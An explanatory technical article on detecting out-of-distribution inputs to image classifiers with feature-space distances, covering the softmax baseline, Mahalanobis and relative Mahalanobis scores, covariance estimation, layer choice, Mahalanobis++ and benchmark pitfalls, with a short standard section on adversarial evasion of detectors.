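# Out-of-distribution detection by distance in feature space, and how it holds up under attack

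## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

An out-of-distribution detector runs beside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, such as a close-up of a house number given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. When the detector flags an input, the surrounding system can hand it to a person, switch to a safe state or withhold an answer.

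### Why the classifier's own confidence is not enough

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the training classes, leaving no probability for "none of these", so even random noise gets a label. The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, and logits of 6 and 0 give it 99.8%.

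Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Taken at face value the number is worthless. They noticed, though, that OOD inputs tend to get a somewhat lower top probability than real ones, so the top probability can still rank inputs even when it misleads as a percentage. That ranking became the softmax baseline, against which nearly every later detector measures itself. (The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also credits the two with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".)

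A network's confidence does not reliably fall as inputs move further from the training data. In ReLU networks, a very common family, the activation function replaces negative values with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the top probability in these networks tends to 1 as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input $x$ multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually stays inside one region. There the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, which drives the top probability towards 1. The theorem needs only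 that no two rows of $V$ are identical. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of lowering confidence, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger before the top probability gets close to 1.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They scaled up noise images until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network still gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%. The problem is milder with ordinary photographs. The same network averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

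The paper also gives a counterexample, a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training input $x_l$. Far from all the training data, every term approaches zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal. This happens because the formula includes distance to the training data. A distance detector adds a similar term to an ordinary network.

### From input to decision

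The network splits into two parts. The encoder $h$ maps the input $x$ to a vector of features $h(x)$, usually the activations just before the class scores, and a last linear layer turns the features into logits. The vector has 512 entries in the residual network that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The detector compares $h(x)$ with a reference set, meaning the training features themselves or statistics computed from them, and produces a distance score $s(x)$. Here a larger score always means further from the training data; many papers use the opposite sign. The last step compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$:

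$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } s(x) > \lambda, \text{ otherwise accept it.}$$

Most of the research concerns the choice of $s$. The best-known choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. Researchers typically set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

The detector is post-hoc, meaning that an engineer can add it to a finished network without changing the weights. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that such detectors are popular because the strongest networks are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and retraining these networks just to add a detector is usually infeasible.

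Detectors measure distance between features because distance between pixels is a poor guide to what an image shows. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image two pixels to the left changes many of its 3,072 numbers but not its content. A bird and an airplane against the same blue sky can be closer in pixels than two birds against different backgrounds. Training pushes the encoder to place images of the same class near each other, because the last layer can't separate the classes otherwise. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, by Mahalanobis distance, matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier, so distances between features do track the classes. They also prefer features to the softmax output because an abnormal input far from the boundary between classes can still receive high confidence.

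Measuring distance in feature space can fail because learning to tell ten classes apart doesn't require an encoder to preserve whatever distinguishes an eleventh. An input far from the training data in every ordinary sense may therefore still land close to it in feature space.

### AUROC, miss rate and a confusing name

Suppose a detector scores five in-distribution inputs and five OOD inputs:

| | Distance scores |
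|---|---|
| In-distribution | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| OOD | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a larger distance score than a random in-distribution input. It does not depend on a choice of threshold. In this example, the OOD input scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 88%. The three exceptions are the OOD scores 5, 6 and 7, which are all below the in-distribution score of 8. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

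The miss rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 8. The detector then accepts the OOD inputs with scores 5, 6 and 7, and the miss rate is 60%.

One awkward in-distribution input caused that gap between the two measures, and a similar gap appears in real results. Lee and colleagues ran a test with CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs. The softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 89.9% but missed 67.5% of the house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis distance on the final features raised the AUROC by only four points, to 93.9%, but cut the miss rate to 45.5%.

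Much of the OOD literature calls the miss rate "FPR95", for false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. The name makes sense if "positive" means in-distribution, because a false positive is then an OOD input wrongly accepted. If the detector is seen as an alarm, a false positive is instead a false alarm, meaning an in-distribution input wrongly flagged. The conformal literature, which sets thresholds with statistical guarantees, uses the term this way. Both meanings occur even within OOD benchmarking. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 20%.

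The meaning of "false positive rate" depends on which class is called positive, so the term does not appear below. "Miss rate at 95% acceptance" refers to the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, and "false alarm rate" to the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. AUROC does not have this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

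Neither AUROC nor the miss rate depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but their rarity affects what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct. If a detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and ten of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it raises about 500 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

### Near and far, and the standard test sets

Researchers generally test a detector on OOD inputs from another dataset. The usual easy pair is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The usual hard pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with either as the training set. CIFAR-100 has a hundred different classes, but both datasets are subsets of the same larger collection, so the pictures look alike and only the objects differ. The easy pair is an example of far OOD, and the hard pair of near OOD. In the first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022), near sets differ from the training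 data only in meaning, while far sets also differ in visual style.

The labels "near" and "far" are imprecise. For ImageNet-1K, a set of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found the classes too varied to sort OOD sets by meaning, so they labelled the sets that were hard for detectors as "near". In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead measured distances between datasets with a separate image-and-text model, which placed SVHN at only a middling distance for a CIFAR network. Far sets are also not always easier to detect. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, for example, the softmax baseline scores 80.3% AUROC on near sets and 77.8% on far ones.

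OpenOOD v1.5 runs about 40 methods under one protocol. It keeps the OOD images for tuning apart from those for testing, with no classes in common, a precaution that matters more than it may seem. Lee and colleagues had tuned the full version of their detector on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they tested on, and it caught 96.4% of house numbers at 95% acceptance. Tuned without any OOD images, it caught 75.8%. Some AUROC results from Zhang and colleagues, in per cent:

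| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Distance to nearby training features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH (prunes and rescales activations) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method performs best on every benchmark, and the ranking on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of the ranking on ImageNet. These figures come only from residual networks, and the ranking also changes with the encoder.

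The ImageNet columns have a further problem, because many of the OOD test images show objects from the 1,000 training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD test sets in common use for ImageNet-1K and found such objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Sometimes a whole class overlapped (hayfield with the ImageNet class hay), and sometimes the object was in the background. These images penalise better detectors, because a strong network that recognises the oranges behind a flying fox gives a confident prediction and is scored as wrong for accepting an OOD input. Cleaning Species improved the miss rate by 25.6% for the softmax baseline and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between them. SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's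 near group for ImageNet, so the near figures in the table are probably too low.

Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, all checked by the three researchers. The Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained vision transformer did best on it of the combinations they tried, in contrast to its results in the table. Even that detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the ImageNet class sea lion, and 84% of donuts, as bagels. NINCO also includes synthetic "unit tests", which some feature-based detectors failed badly. With one convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black image, while the softmax baseline rejected them all. By 2025, Müller and Hein had lowered the best miss rate on NINCO to 18.4%.

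All these benchmarks count an image as OOD if it shows none of the training classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore in-distribution for a classifier trained on dogs, even though it comes from a different distribution of images, but detectors often flag it as OOD. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the in-distribution side of the ImageNet test, the AUROC of most methods on near-OOD sets fell by more than ten points.

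### When someone chooses the input

The OOD inputs discussed so far arise by accident. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the system's output. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of this change, measured either as the largest change to any pixel value or as the Euclidean length of the whole change. Without a budget, the attacker's problem would be trivial, since they could replace the input with a different picture.

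The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends a per-pixel budget in one step. The attacker picks a quantity $L$ to increase, such as the classifier's error, computes how $L$ responds to each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the helpful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and then pulling the result back within the budget and the valid pixel range. It takes more computation and generally finds more damaging inputs. Hein and colleagues ran 200 such steps on noise images to raise their CIFAR-10 network's confidence, with a budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Before the attack, using that confidence as a detector separated noise from real photographs with an AUROC of 82.7%. After the attack, the AUROC was 3.5%, far below chance, because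 the network was now more confident on the noise than on the photographs.

Evasion makes the detector score an input as in-distribution when it should flag it. Against a distance detector, the attacker can do this by setting $L$ to $-s(x)$, which moves the input's features toward the training data. A forced false alarm makes the detector score an in-distribution input as OOD, which can be enough to put a system out of service. The evasion step also has a use in defence. Lee and colleagues apply one small step of this kind to every test input before scoring it, because in their experiments it widened the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores.

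How much an attacker can do depends on their access. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, and also the detector's reference set when attacking the detector, so they can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target.

An attack is oblivious if it targets the classifier and ignores the detector, even if the attacker has all of the classifier's weights. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to defeat it too, so the input must both get the wrong label and have a distance score below the threshold. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.8% for their detector on a CIFAR-10 network against the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method for fooling classifiers. This attack was oblivious because it optimised against the classifier alone, so the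 result doesn't show how well the detector would perform against an adaptive attack.

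## Mahalanobis distance to the class averages

The score that Lee and colleagues proposed starts from one average feature vector per class. If $N_k$ of the $N$ training inputs belong to class $k$, its average is

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i)$$

The straight-line (Euclidean) distance to the nearest average could already serve as a detector. It treats a deviation of 3 units the same in every direction, though, even if the training features often stray that far in one direction and almost never in another. The covariance matrix records this difference. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and its other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. Lee and colleagues estimate a single matrix for all the classes, from each training input's deviation from its own class average:

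$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_k\big)^\top$$

The distance score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

$$s(x) = \min_k\,\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_k\big)$$

The inverse covariance matrix divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so a deviation counts for more where the training features vary less. For ten classes and 512 features, the reference set is ten class averages and one 512-by-512 matrix. Once the detector has these, it no longer needs the training images.

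For example, suppose two equally common classes have averages at (0, 0) and (10, 0) in a space with two features. Their shared covariance is diagonal, with a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. Point A at (3, 0) and point B at (0, 3) are both 3 units from the nearer average, (0, 0). The squared Mahalanobis distance to that average is $3^2/4 = 2.25$ for A and $3^2/0.25 = 36$ for B. A is therefore 1.5 standard deviations away, which is ordinary, while B is 6 standard deviations away.

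### The link to softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the score through Gaussian discriminant analysis, a classical way of building a classifier. Suppose that the features $h$ of class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma$, and that the class makes up a share $\pi_k$ of all inputs. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(k\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_k\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)\Big)$$

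Multiplying out the exponent produces a term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. What remains is a softmax over the logits

$$\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k$$

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian and all classes share the same covariance, the class scores that go into the softmax are linear in the features, like the logits from the last layer of an ordinary network. Lee and colleagues concluded from this that features trained under a softmax might also be Gaussian around their class averages.

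Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but a network with a softmax can have features that are distributed differently. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) make this objection in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* The last layer compares features by inner products, so the classes tend to stretch outwards from the origin in different directions, like spokes. One shared covariance can't describe that, and in their plot of a digit classifier with two final features, the fitted ellipses match the classes badly.

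The derivation is still useful because the cancelled term is the part of the distance that softmax probabilities leave out. In the example, the difference between the two logits depends only on the first feature. The softmax gives A a 99.3% probability of being in the first class and gives B more than 99.999%, the same as for an input exactly at the class average. B's six standard deviations increase its Mahalanobis distance but don't affect these probabilities.

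### Two additions and what each one contributed

The full detector adds two steps to this score. Input pre-processing applies one fast gradient sign step that lowers the distance score, and the detector then scores the altered input:

$$\hat{x} = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s(x)\big)$$

Although the step brings every input closer to the training data, it helps detection because a small change to the input typically moves the score of an in-distribution input further than that of an OOD input. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) describe this empirical regularity in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. The step requires computing a gradient for each input.

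The other addition is a weighted sum over layers. At the end of every block of the network, the detector averages each feature map over the image and computes a score $s_\ell(x)$ using that layer's own class averages and covariance. It then adds up the scores with weights $\alpha_\ell$. A logistic regression learns the weights from in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples, so a layer that doesn't help can get a weight near zero.

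Lee and colleagues measured how much each step contributed, using a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as OOD inputs. For comparison, they included ODIN, an earlier detector that divides the logits by a constant and applies a similar pre-processing step to the softmax score.

| Detector | House numbers detected at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 32.5% | 89.9% |
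| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with pre-processing | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with weighted layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance performs much worse than ODIN, and either addition alone closes most of the gap to 100%. Much of the method's early reputation therefore depends on the additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on known house numbers. Later work has mostly gone back to the plain distance on the final features.

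### Directions with little variance

If the Gaussian assumption is so doubtful, the score must work for some other reason. Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for it by splitting the distance into separate directions. A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along $v_i$. The squared distance to an average $\mu$ is then a plain sum:

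$$(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)=\sum_i\frac{\big(v_i^\top(h-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

In the example, the eigenvectors are the two axes, and a deviation along the second axis counts sixteen times as much as an equal deviation along the first.

The test again used a CIFAR-10 residual network with 512 final features. A logistic regression on just the nine directions of largest variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as on all 512 features, while one on the other 503 directions reached only 20.5%. But those 503 directions were better for detecting house numbers. The Mahalanobis distance over them had an AUROC of 94.1%, as good as the full distance, compared with 88.1% over the top nine and 89.3% for the plain Euclidean distance. Training leaves in-distribution features with very little spread in the 503 directions, and unfamiliar images spread out more there.

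The score did not even need the class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and measured the distance to the overall average. The AUROC was 93.9%, the same as for the class-based score. With both of Lee and colleagues' additions, the two versions reached 99.10% and 99.14%. On this test, then, the score depends little on how well an input fits a particular class.

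This suggested that the distance and the softmax would complement each other, so Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score as another input to the logistic regression that weights the layers. For a CIFAR-100 network tested against TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken photographs not used for tuning, the AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 74.1% for the class-free distance and 86.3% for the combination.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

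For near OOD inputs, unlike for house numbers, the low-variance directions can make detection worse. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with OOD inputs from CIFAR-10. In the 120 directions of largest variance, the OOD inputs had clearly larger distances on average than the CIFAR-100 test images. In the remaining directions, the average distances were about the same. There are so many of these directions that they make up a large part of the total distance, and their random variation obscures the difference in the top 120. The total distance gave an AUROC of 75.0%.

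Their fix subtracts the distance under a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to all the training features without regard to class:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_k\Big[(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)\Big]-(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

This score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to a constant and a factor of −2. The ratio compares how probable the features are under the best-fitting class with how probable they are under a background model of training features in general. A feature vector that is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes is improbable under both, so the two effects cancel. In the CIFAR experiment, the contribution of the later directions fell to almost nothing, and the AUROC rose to 81.1%.

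In the example, the overall average is (5, 0). The global variance along the first feature is the variance within a class plus the variance of the class averages, $4+25=29$. The averages don't differ along the second feature, so its variance stays at 0.25. The global distance is $(3-5)^2/29\approx0.14$ for A and $25/29+36\approx36.86$ for B, and subtracting it reverses their order:

| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Softmax probability of the first class | Relative score |
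|---|---|---|---|
| Class average (0, 0) | 0 | over 99.999% | −0.86 |
| A (3, 0) | 2.25 | 99.3% | 2.11 |
| B (0, 3) | 36 | over 99.999% | −0.86 |

A has moved towards the other class, as an image of an unfamiliar but related object might, and the relative score ranks it as more suspicious than B. B now scores the same as the class average, and would do so even at (0, 300), because the second feature no longer affects the score.

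The same thing happens with any number of classes. The global covariance always equals the shared covariance plus the covariance of the class averages, and $K$ averages can differ from one another in at most $K-1$ directions. The relative score therefore depends on at most $K-1$ combinations of the features, which is nine for CIFAR-10, and these are the same combinations that determine the softmax probabilities in the Gaussian model. That probably explains why its results tend to lie close to those of the softmax baseline. These are AUROC figures from Ren and colleagues, with the training set named first:

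| Test | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomic sequences, trained from scratch | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, fine-tuned vision transformer | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Genomic sequences, fine-tuned BERT | 55.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% |

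The gain depends on the encoder. With networks pretrained on large datasets and not fine-tuned, the relative score beat the plain distance in every comparison, by 3 to 17 points. After fine-tuning on the training classes, the plain distance did about as well in most cases and slightly better with the vision transformer. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't separate the classes, which leaves less for the subtraction to cancel. The exception was the genomic data, where the plain distance got worse with training. Its AUROC peaked at 66.2% early on and fell to 53.1% while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%.

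The example suggests that the relative score should do worse on far OOD inputs, and with some networks it does. In Müller and Hein's results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the relative score lowered the miss rate on near sets from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised it on far sets from 32.2% to 61.2%. Two deeper residual networks followed the same pattern, but many other architectures did not. For one SwinV2 transformer, the relative score lowered the miss rate from 69.8% to 61.1% on near sets and from 22.7% to 20.8% on far sets. B is an extreme case, since real OOD inputs seldom deviate purely in the directions that the relative score ignores, but the risk is real for someone who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect.

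### Estimating the covariance from too little data

In practice, the covariance matrix has to be estimated from data. For 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the sample happens to vary too little in some direction, the eigenvalue for that direction is too small, and inverting the matrix gives the direction too much weight. The directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found informative are therefore also the most exposed to estimation error.

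In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated training and test points from the same Gaussian and fitted the mean and covariance to the training points only. As the number of dimensions grew, the test points lay further from the fitted model, although they came from the same distribution as the training points. With $d$ features, the squared distances of the training points average exactly $d$, whatever their distribution. If the model is fitted to $n$ training points from a Gaussian, fresh points from that Gaussian average roughly $dn/(n-d-2)$. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training points, that is about 3,300 instead of 2,000, so a threshold set on the training features would reject nearly every legitimate input.

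A threshold from held-out data avoids those false alarms but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. With 5,000 training points, Maciejewski and colleagues found that an OOD input had to lie at an (unsquared) distance above 62 to stand out from fresh in-distribution points. With 20,000 points, a distance of 50 was enough. They also simulated two classes with 2,000 features and a cluster of outliers close to one class. With 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. This is not very surprising, because 2,000 points minus two fitted averages leave at least two directions with no measured variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. A method based on the local density around neighbouring points stayed above 80% on the same data, and the Mahalanobis distance came close to it with 10,000 points per class.

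Sharing one covariance matrix across the classes makes the estimate more reliable, since CIFAR-10 then supplies 50,000 deviations instead of 5,000. Keeping only the diagonal is a more drastic remedy. It requires just one variance per feature but discards the correlations, which can carry a lot of the signal. When Maciejewski and colleagues correlated 1,000 of the simulated in-distribution features and left the outliers uncorrelated, their statistic for the separation between the two groups rose from 95 to 1,278. The differences between correlated features vary little, which made the uncorrelated outliers easier to detect. On image benchmarks, no variant was always best, and plain Euclidean distance sometimes beat them all.

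Shrinkage, a standard technique in statistics, is a compromise between these options. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\,\Sigma+\gamma\,\bar\lambda\,I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises small eigenvalues and lowers large ones, so the inverse exists and no single direction can get an extreme weight. At $\gamma=1$ the score is the Euclidean distance up to a constant. In the example, $\gamma=0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. A's score rises only from 2.25 to 2.36, but B's drops from 36 to 20.6. Shrinkage stabilises the estimate by weakening the low-variance directions, including any signal they hold, so too much of it can hurt detection as much as too little.

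*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance estimate dynamically instead of keeping it fixed. With an 18-layer residual network, this raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%. The adjustment also improved the relative score.

### Which layer to use

The best layer for measuring the distance depends on what is unusual about the input. Lee and colleagues had already noticed that early layers often separated OOD inputs better than the final features, and their weighted sum was meant to exploit this. Anthony and Kamnitsas tested whether any single layer or weighting could serve for all OOD inputs. They trained an 18-layer residual network on chest X-rays and computed a separate Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. (They used a separate covariance for each class.)

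They began by adding artificial marks to held-out X-rays. Grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and hard to detect at the last hidden layer. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and tuning the layer weights for one kind of mark made the other harder to detect.

Two realistic tests showed the same pattern. In one, the network learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from X-rays that showed no medical devices, and the OOD inputs were X-rays showing a pacemaker. In the other, it learned from men's X-rays, and the OOD inputs were women's.

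| Where the distance is measured | AUROC, pacemakers | AUROC, women's X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| All layers, equal weights | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| All layers except the last hidden one | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Best single layer, chosen in hindsight | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At the last hidden layer, the detector does little better than guessing. A pacemaker has no bearing on whether there is fluid around the lungs, so the network doesn't need to retain information about it that far. The last row is an upper limit that an engineer couldn't count on reaching, because Anthony and Kamnitsas needed the OOD images to find the best layer, and the best layer differed between the two tests.

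Their alternative is to run a separate detector for each of four stages of the network and flag an input if any detector does. With thresholds chosen on both tests together, the four detectors averaged 71.4% accuracy over in-distribution and OOD inputs, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum. Both figures come from tuning on the same OOD images used for testing. Using four detectors can also increase false alarms. If each flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, together they can flag up to 20%.

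### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

With large networks trained on ImageNet, most researchers measure the distance on the final features only, and the results vary widely between networks. Müller and Hein set out to explain why SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, missed 58.2% of the OOD images in NINCO, while a less accurate vision transformer (84.5%) missed only 31.3%. The second network was trained with augreg, a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation.

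The difference lay in the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their squared lengths in a space of about a thousand dimensions would cluster tightly around $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\|\mu_k\|^2$, where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. Müller and Hein sampled artificial features from the fitted Gaussians and found that their lengths hardly varied within a class. The lengths of SwinV2-B's real features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning extreme values were much more common than under a Gaussian. The augreg transformer's features behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

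The shared covariance also fitted SwinV2-B badly. Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the augreg transformer.

These violations make feature length a confounder. In SwinV2-B, inputs with long feature vectors got large distance scores and inputs with short ones got small scores, whether or not they were in-distribution. In the example, halving B's features to (0, 1.5) cuts its squared distance from 36 to 9 without changing its direction. Müller and Hein ran the same kind of test on SwinV2-B, multiplying the features of all the OOD images by a constant and leaving the in-distribution features unchanged. The detector caught every OOD image when the features were doubled and missed every one when they were halved. It also missed them all when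 the constant was zero, which gave every OOD image the same all-zero feature vector.

A detector that accepts the zero vector will accept any image that barely activates the network. This explains why the Mahalanobis distance failed so badly on all-black images and other synthetic tests, since plain images with little variation tend to produce short feature vectors. But ordinary OOD photographs often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, contrary to earlier reports that OOD inputs generally have short ones.

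Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat h(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The method computes the class averages, the covariance and each test input's score from these unit-length vectors. It needs no retraining and has nothing to tune. For SwinV2-B, normalisation brought the features closer to a Gaussian and cut the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. At 95% acceptance, the wrongly flagged ImageNet test images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after.

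They tested the method on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. These are some of the miss rates on NINCO at 95% acceptance:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 85.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 61.0% |
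| Average of 44 networks | 84.4% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

After normalisation, SwinV2-B missed the same share of OOD images as the augreg transformer had without it. Normalisation made the augreg transformer slightly worse, as one would expect if its feature lengths were never a problem. The augreg transformer's advantage is fragile. Augreg2 started from the same pretrained weights and differs only in the settings of the final fine-tuning, yet the plain distance missed more than twice as many OOD images with it. Müller and Hein do not know why the original augreg training produces features that work so well with the plain distance.

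Normalisation lowered the average miss rate over the five OOD sets in the OpenOOD benchmark from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped 41 of the 44 networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the methods compared for 30 of the networks. Normalisation lowered the relative score's miss rate by less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. In 17 synthetic noise tests, a miss rate of 10% or more counted as a failure. The plain distance failed 10 of these tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a transformer pretrained on images and captions, while Mahalanobis++ failed none with either network.

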